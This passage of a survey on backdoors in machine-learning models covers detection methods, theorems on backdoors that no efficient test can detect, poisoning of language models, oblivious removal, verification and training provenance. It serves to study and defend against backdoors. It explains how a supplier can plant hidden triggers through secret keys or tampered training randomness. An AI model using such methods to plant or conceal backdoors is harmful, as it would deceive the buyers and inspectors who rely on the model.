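The argument still allows some backdoors to be detected. A yellow square that makes a classifier label stop signs as speed limits is easy to recognise as suspicious, because people know that yellow squares have nothing to do with speed limits. That knowledge is an assumption about the data, and Khaddaj and colleagues argue that every defence relies on a similar one. Neural Cleanse assumes that triggers are small. Some methods assume that poisoned and clean images form separate groups inside the network, while others assume that poisoned images do not help the model classify clean ones. An attacker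 who knows which assumption a defence makes can try to design a backdoor that violates it.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose that the trigger is the strongest feature in the training data. If g(k) is the model's average output on images with a certain feature when k training images contain it, the feature's strength is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

A feature's strength is how much the correct class's average lead grows when one more training image has the feature. If the lead rises from 2.00 to 2.02, the feature's strength at that number of images is 0.02. The method relies on the assumption that the trigger is stronger than any other feature found in the same number of images.

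To estimate strengths, they trained 100,000 small CIFAR-10 models per attack setting, each on a random part of the data. In seven of the eight settings, the estimated strength separated poisoned images from clean ones with an AUC between 0.970 and 0.999. In the eighth, the AUC was only 0.609 because the attacker had poisoned so many images that half the data was enough to teach the backdoor fully, and adding another poisoned image made no difference. Training on 30% of the data instead raised the AUC to 0.993.

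The failure exposes a gap in their justification. They correctly reason that a successful backdoor must raise the model's response as the number of poisoned images goes from zero to the full number, so the feature must be strong somewhere in that range. But the test measures strength at only one point, where the response may already have levelled off.

When the assumption held, removing the most suspicious images, usually 10% of the dataset, and retraining restored accuracy on triggered images to 83–85% in all eight settings. But the method needs enormous computation and the training data, so it cannot help an inspector who has only a finished model. It also does not identify intent, and will remove a natural feature that is stronger than the trigger. Khaddaj and colleagues accept this because such a feature would make an even better trigger.

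Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, make detection possible by restricting the attacker. They define a game in four steps:

1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f.
2. A random draw from that distribution sets the trigger x*.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* that gives a different answer from f at x*, but differs from f on at most a share ε of random inputs.
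4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and has to say which.

It matters that the attacker chooses f before seeing the trigger x*. Suppose every function in the game returns 1 for exactly one special input and 0 for all others. If the attacker could choose f after seeing x*, they could make x* the special input of f and give f* a different special input at random. In both cases the defender would see a function with one random special input, and another input for which it returns 0, so no detector could do better than guessing. This is the same symmetry as in the argument about hats, since nothing in the functions marks one as the original.

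If the attacker chooses the trigger at random after the original function f is fixed, a defender with unlimited computing power can test a suspicious input. The defender learns from a small random sample of answers from the function it received and predicts that function's answer for the input. The sample will probably miss the few inputs that the attacker changed, so the prediction tends to match f. The defender repeats this with new samples, takes a majority vote of the predictions, and rejects the input if the vote disagrees with the received function's actual answer.

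Christiano and colleagues prove that this works reliably when ε, the fraction of random inputs the backdoor affects, is much smaller than 1/d. Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that functions of the given type can label in every possible way. For large neural networks, d can be in the millions, so the guarantee would cover only backdoors that affect extremely few random inputs. The defender also has to judge a particular input, which is easier than judging a whole model without knowing the trigger. Real attackers also choose their triggers, sometimes picking ones that resemble natural features.

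EX-RAY relies on a different assumption, that a planted trigger uses features foreign to the target class. This works for many polygon and filter triggers, but it cannot distinguish an association with hats that an attacker planted from one that came from the photographer's pictures. If the two models are the same, EX-RAY must return the same result for both.

Whether it matters that a backdoor was planted depends on what the inspection is for. Tao and colleagues define backdoor vulnerability without reference to intent, because an attacker can exploit a natural weakness just as easily as a planted one. A user who only wants a safer model can treat both the same way. Repeatedly training one clean CIFAR-10 model on newly found patches reduced the patches' success rate from 95.0% to 26.9%, while the model's accuracy fell from 93.1% to 91.0%. Liu and colleagues object that developers should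 not be blamed for weaknesses that no one planted, and that users can often keep such models if they know the limits. To accuse a supplier of planting a backdoor, an inspector would need evidence about how the model was made as well as a pattern that fools it.

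## Backdoors that perturbation probes miss

A probe can find a backdoor only if the backdoor changes something the probe measures. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that for some kinds of model, a supplier can plant a backdoor that no practical test will detect. The proofs do not cover the typical poisoned image classifier, but they mean that a clean test result cannot guarantee in general that a model has no backdoor. Some defences avoid this problem by not relying on detection, but each works only under certain conditions and most need substantial resources.

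### The undetectability theorems

Suppose a bank pays a supplier to train a classifier that approves or rejects loans. The supplier keeps a secret key that lets its holder change any application slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount, so that the classifier approves it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues call such a backdoor undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the classifier from an honestly trained one. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem.

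| What the inspector can examine | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to queries | Any classifier, from any training procedure | One-way functions exist |
| Everything, including training data and random numbers | Networks with one hidden layer of random cosine features | Certain lattice problems are hard |
| Everything, as above | Networks with one hidden layer of random ReLU neurons | Sparse PCA is hard |

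One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most modern cryptography needs them. The lattice problems involve finding short vectors in a regular grid with many dimensions, and some encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on their difficulty. Sparse PCA involves finding a faint pattern in only a few of many variables.

The first result applies to every classifier but hides the backdoor only from someone limited to queries. Someone who reads the weights might notice an unusual component and suspect a backdoor. Trigger inversion would still fail, because without the key, no efficient search could find an input on which the backdoored classifier and the original give different answers.

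The other two results hold even under full inspection. The supplier can run the agreed training algorithm on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers. But these backdoors are easier to copy, because anyone who learns how one input was altered can alter others the same way.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) extends undetectability under full inspection to some deep networks, even for an inspector with unlimited computing power. Clean models of this kind must therefore almost always have the weakness that the backdoor exploits, because otherwise an unlimited search for it would tell clean and backdoored models apart. The supplier's advantage is knowing how to exploit that weakness.

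### The contrast with natural adversarial examples

Anyone who can study a model can use PGD to look for natural adversarial examples, but using one of these backdoors requires the key. The backdoor can also work with a much smaller change to the input. For inputs with d features, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues put the size of a natural adversarial perturbation at about √d and that of their backdoor perturbation at about d^ε, where ε is a small positive exponent, not the perturbation budget. Multiplying d by 100 multiplies √d by 10 but d^0.1 by only about 1.6.

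This comparison describes how the perturbations grow with the input dimension d, not their sizes in a particular network. The √d figure comes from a geometric argument that random inputs probably lie within √d of a class boundary, and many lie much closer. On CIFAR-10, √d is about 55, but a perturbation within the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 has an ℓ2 norm of at most 1.7. Finding a small perturbation that changes the classification is therefore not evidence of a cryptographic backdoor.

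The theorems also limit what a robustness test can show. Even if a training method always produces classifiers with no adversarial examples, a supplier could return a classifier that has an adversarial example near every input but that no efficient test can distinguish from the method's output.

### What the theorems mean for a probe

The theorems rule out any efficient way to tell these backdoored models from clean ones. A sensitivity score or map of gradients that differed noticeably between them would provide one, so the AUC of any such probe must be close to 0.5. The same applies to probes not yet invented. The first theorem covers only probes that use queries, such as Attack to Defend, while the other two also cover trigger inversion, neuron noise and path tracing.

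The theorems describe what happens as models grow, but do not specify how large a network must be before practical tests fail. They also compare a backdoored model with clean models from the same training procedure, so a probe could still give an unusual result for both the backdoored and clean models.

### How far this is from ordinary poisoning

The two full-inspection results apply to networks whose first layer of weights stays random, whereas in most image classifiers every layer is trained. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues describe these results as a proof of concept and leave open whether the backdoors would survive further training. They also suspect that poisoned data would usually leave statistical traces that existing defences can detect.

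Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, proves that a backdoor planted only through the labels of poisoned data cannot have this kind of cryptographic protection. In the proof, training is a way to learn the rule that decides which inputs are triggers. If training on 10,000 labelled examples teaches a model this rule, a defender with 10,000 similar examples can learn it by running the same training. The attacker therefore cannot plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

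Kaneko tested this on four language models, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023 as inputs. Under an easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, a list was a trigger if the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, left a remainder of at least 512 when divided by 1,024. After training with 10,000 triggers, the backdoored models separated new triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy under the easy rule, and the defender's models with 85% to 93%. Under the hard rule, both groups stayed at about 50%, although the backdoored models had memorised most of their training examples.

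The theorem assumes that the defender already has representative examples labelled as triggers or non-triggers, which an inspector usually lacks. In another experiment, Kaneko used trigger inversion to find such examples. The defender could then learn triggers that required up to eight strings to appear together, but most runs failed when ten were required. The search also targeted the attacker's chosen response, which an inspector would not normally know.

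The result does not cover backdoors planted by other means, such as editing the weights, which may not concentrate errors in one class. Some planted behaviour lies outside the scanned weights or stays inactive until a later step.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes methods that remove a backdoor without looking for it, and compares them to washing your hands, which removes germs whether or not you can see them. The methods need only query access to the model, and their guarantees depend on properties of the correct answers, not on how the supplier built the model.

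In the simplest case, the correct output is close to a linear function of the input. To find the output for a suspicious input x*, the program avoids submitting x* itself:

1. Choose two random inputs that lie on a straight line with x*, in such a way that each looks like an ordinary input on its own.
2. Submit both to the model, which is probably accurate on them because it is accurate on most inputs.
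3. Extend the line through the two outputs back to x*.
4. Repeat with other pairs and take the median.

Suppose the two inputs are 10 and 11 steps from x*, and the model returns 32 and 35. The output rises by 3 per step, so extrapolating to x* gives 32 − 30 = 2. The output the backdoor would return for x* does not affect this result.

Small errors can grow, however. If the model returns 32.1 and 34.9 instead, the estimated slope is 2.8 and the answer becomes 4.1, so errors of 0.1 in the outputs produce an error of 2.1 in the answer. With n input features, the method guarantees an answer within δ only if the model is usually accurate to within δ/(20n), which is about 0.00002 for 3,072 features and a δ of 1.

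The method needs no labelled data, and the number of queries does not grow with n, whereas learning a linear function from scratch takes a number of examples at least proportional to n. A refined version of the method reduces the growth in error from about n to about n^0.9, but it needs labelled data and assumes that noise in the true labels is harmless.

The same idea works when the correct output is close to a polynomial, but much less accurately. For a polynomial of degree k in n features, errors can grow by a factor of about (nk²)^k, which is about 150 million for degree 2 and 3,072 features. Another version produces a whole clean model instead of one answer at a time. It works on yes-or-no features when the correct labels are close to a function with a few strong components, such as a shallow decision tree.

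These conditions make the method unsuitable for ordinary image classifiers, since nobody has shown that the correct label of a photograph is close to such a simple function of its pixels. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their results as preliminary. A useful method must also take fewer resources than training a new model, because a user with enough data and computing power could replace the suspect one.

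Randomised smoothing is easier to apply. It averages the model's outputs over noisy copies of an input, and Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that this neutralises backdoor perturbations much smaller than the noise. Larger triggers require more noise, which reduces accuracy on clean inputs. The method also relies on the model classifying most nearby inputs correctly, and a malicious supplier could supply a model that doesn't.

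### Proving that a kind of trigger does not exist

The goal of formal verification is to prove that no trigger of a specified kind exists. Such a proof rules out both planted and natural triggers, so verification does not have to distinguish between them.

Pham and Sun (2022), in *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, tried to prove that no fixed 3-by-3-pixel patch, at any position, sends images to a given class more than a stated share of the time. Their program lets the patch's pixels take any allowed values and calculates a range for every neuron that covers every value it could then have. If these ranges show that no single patch can send every image in a group to the target class, the group is safe.

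To extend this result to all images, they test many random groups. A patch that works on 90% of images works on all five images in a random group with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. If such a patch exists, at most 41% of groups can be safe. So if the program proves clearly more than 41% of groups safe, such a patch is unlikely to exist. This guarantee is statistical, and they set its chance of error at 1% in the main tests.

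Pham and Sun first tried to verify 51 classifiers of handwritten digits for each of the ten target classes. Most of the networks had 50 or fewer neurons per layer. In 455 of the 510 cases, they proved that no patch could make the network assign all the tested images, drawn from a set of 100, to the target class. This guarantee is weak because a patch that works on all but one of these images could still exist.

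They then tested the 90% success rate on six small networks. With groups of five images, they verified three networks for all ten classes and a fourth for nine. The average time per class ranged from about half an hour to the ten-hour limit. When they lowered the success rate to 80%, the program found two working patches in one of the clean networks.

The proof covers only the kind of trigger in the specification. A proof that rules out a 3-by-3 patch does not rule out a larger patch or a pattern computed separately for each image. *Relational DNN Verification With Cross Executional Bound Refinement* (2024) instead checks for universal perturbations, where a single change within an ℓ∞ limit makes a model misclassify every image in a group. If either kind of proof fails, a trigger may exist, or the calculated ranges may be too wide to rule one out.

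Verifying that a network has no backdoor is also hard in principle. Certifying robustness requires checking that every allowed change to one image leaves the answer correct, while finding a trigger requires determining whether a single pattern works for every input in some set. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) proves that, for ReLU networks and triggers built from a fixed list of values, the trigger problem belongs to a higher complexity class. Unless a widely held belief in complexity theory is wrong, no method can always solve it with a manageable number of robustness checks. This result concerns the hardest cases, so verification may still be practical for particular networks.

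A proof about a network's exact mathematical function may also not hold for the deployed model. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) shows that a network's behaviour can depend on the numerical precision of the system that runs it.

### Controlling how the model is made

A buyer can rely on a model's provenance, the record of where it came from and how its developers made it. The easiest form to provide is a digital signature on the model file. According to *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026), the chipmaker NVIDIA uses a standard from the Open Source Security Foundation to sign all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue. A signature identifies the signer and reveals later changes to the file, but the signer could have planted a backdoor before signing. Converting the weights to lower precision produces a new file that the original signature does not cover.

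*AIBoMGen* (2026) presents a training platform that issues a signed record of the dataset, the training settings and the finished model. A buyer can check each file against its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes. The buyer still has to trust the platform, because a hash identifies a file but doesn't show how it was produced. Cesarano and Monperrus (2026), in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems*, point out that repeating the training would not confirm the record either, since it does not reproduce the weights bit for bit. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) finds no efficient way in current practice to tie a model cryptographically to a record of its training data.

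A zero-knowledge proof of training can provide this link. The supplier commits to a dataset, which fixes its contents without revealing them, and then proves that each training step used that data correctly. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that such proofs take milliseconds to seconds to check but far longer to produce. For language models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, proving one step of a light form of fine-tuning took two to four minutes on one graphics processor, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At two minutes per step, proving 10,000 steps would take about two weeks. Image classifiers are smaller, and *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) cites a system that produces training proofs for networks with 10 million parameters in tens of seconds.

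Xia and colleagues also describe alternatives that require less computation. Secure hardware can certify a computation, but the buyer must trust the hardware's manufacturer. Alternatively, several providers can run the same training and resolve any differences in their results, which works if at least one of them is honest.

A valid proof of training does not rule out a backdoor. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues warn that the buyer must also supply or verify the random numbers used in training, since tampering with those was enough to plant their backdoors. For ordinary poisoning, the dataset is a bigger problem than the random numbers. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) excludes attacks in which the supplier freely chooses or forges the committed data. If the supplier commits to a dataset full of stop signs with yellow squares and false labels, honest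 training on it will produce both a backdoor and a valid proof.

The buyer therefore needs to supply the data or have someone trustworthy inspect it. Inspection has limits. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that nothing distinguishes a trigger from a natural feature without further assumptions. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues consider the problem much harder when the supplier also chooses the data and designs the training method, and they leave that case open.

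The buyer must also control the program that runs the model, because an extra branch in that program can override the result regardless of the weights. In February 2024, researchers disclosed that about 100 models on Hugging Face, the main public repository, carried malicious code that ran when someone loaded them. Loading only the weights into a trusted copy of a published design avoids both dangers if the surrounding software is sound. Checking that software is a large task. Cesarano and Monperrus examined 48 open-source projects that together could form a complete AI system and found that they depended on 11,508 software packages. NIST calls protecting models against poisoned components from suppliers a critical open problem.
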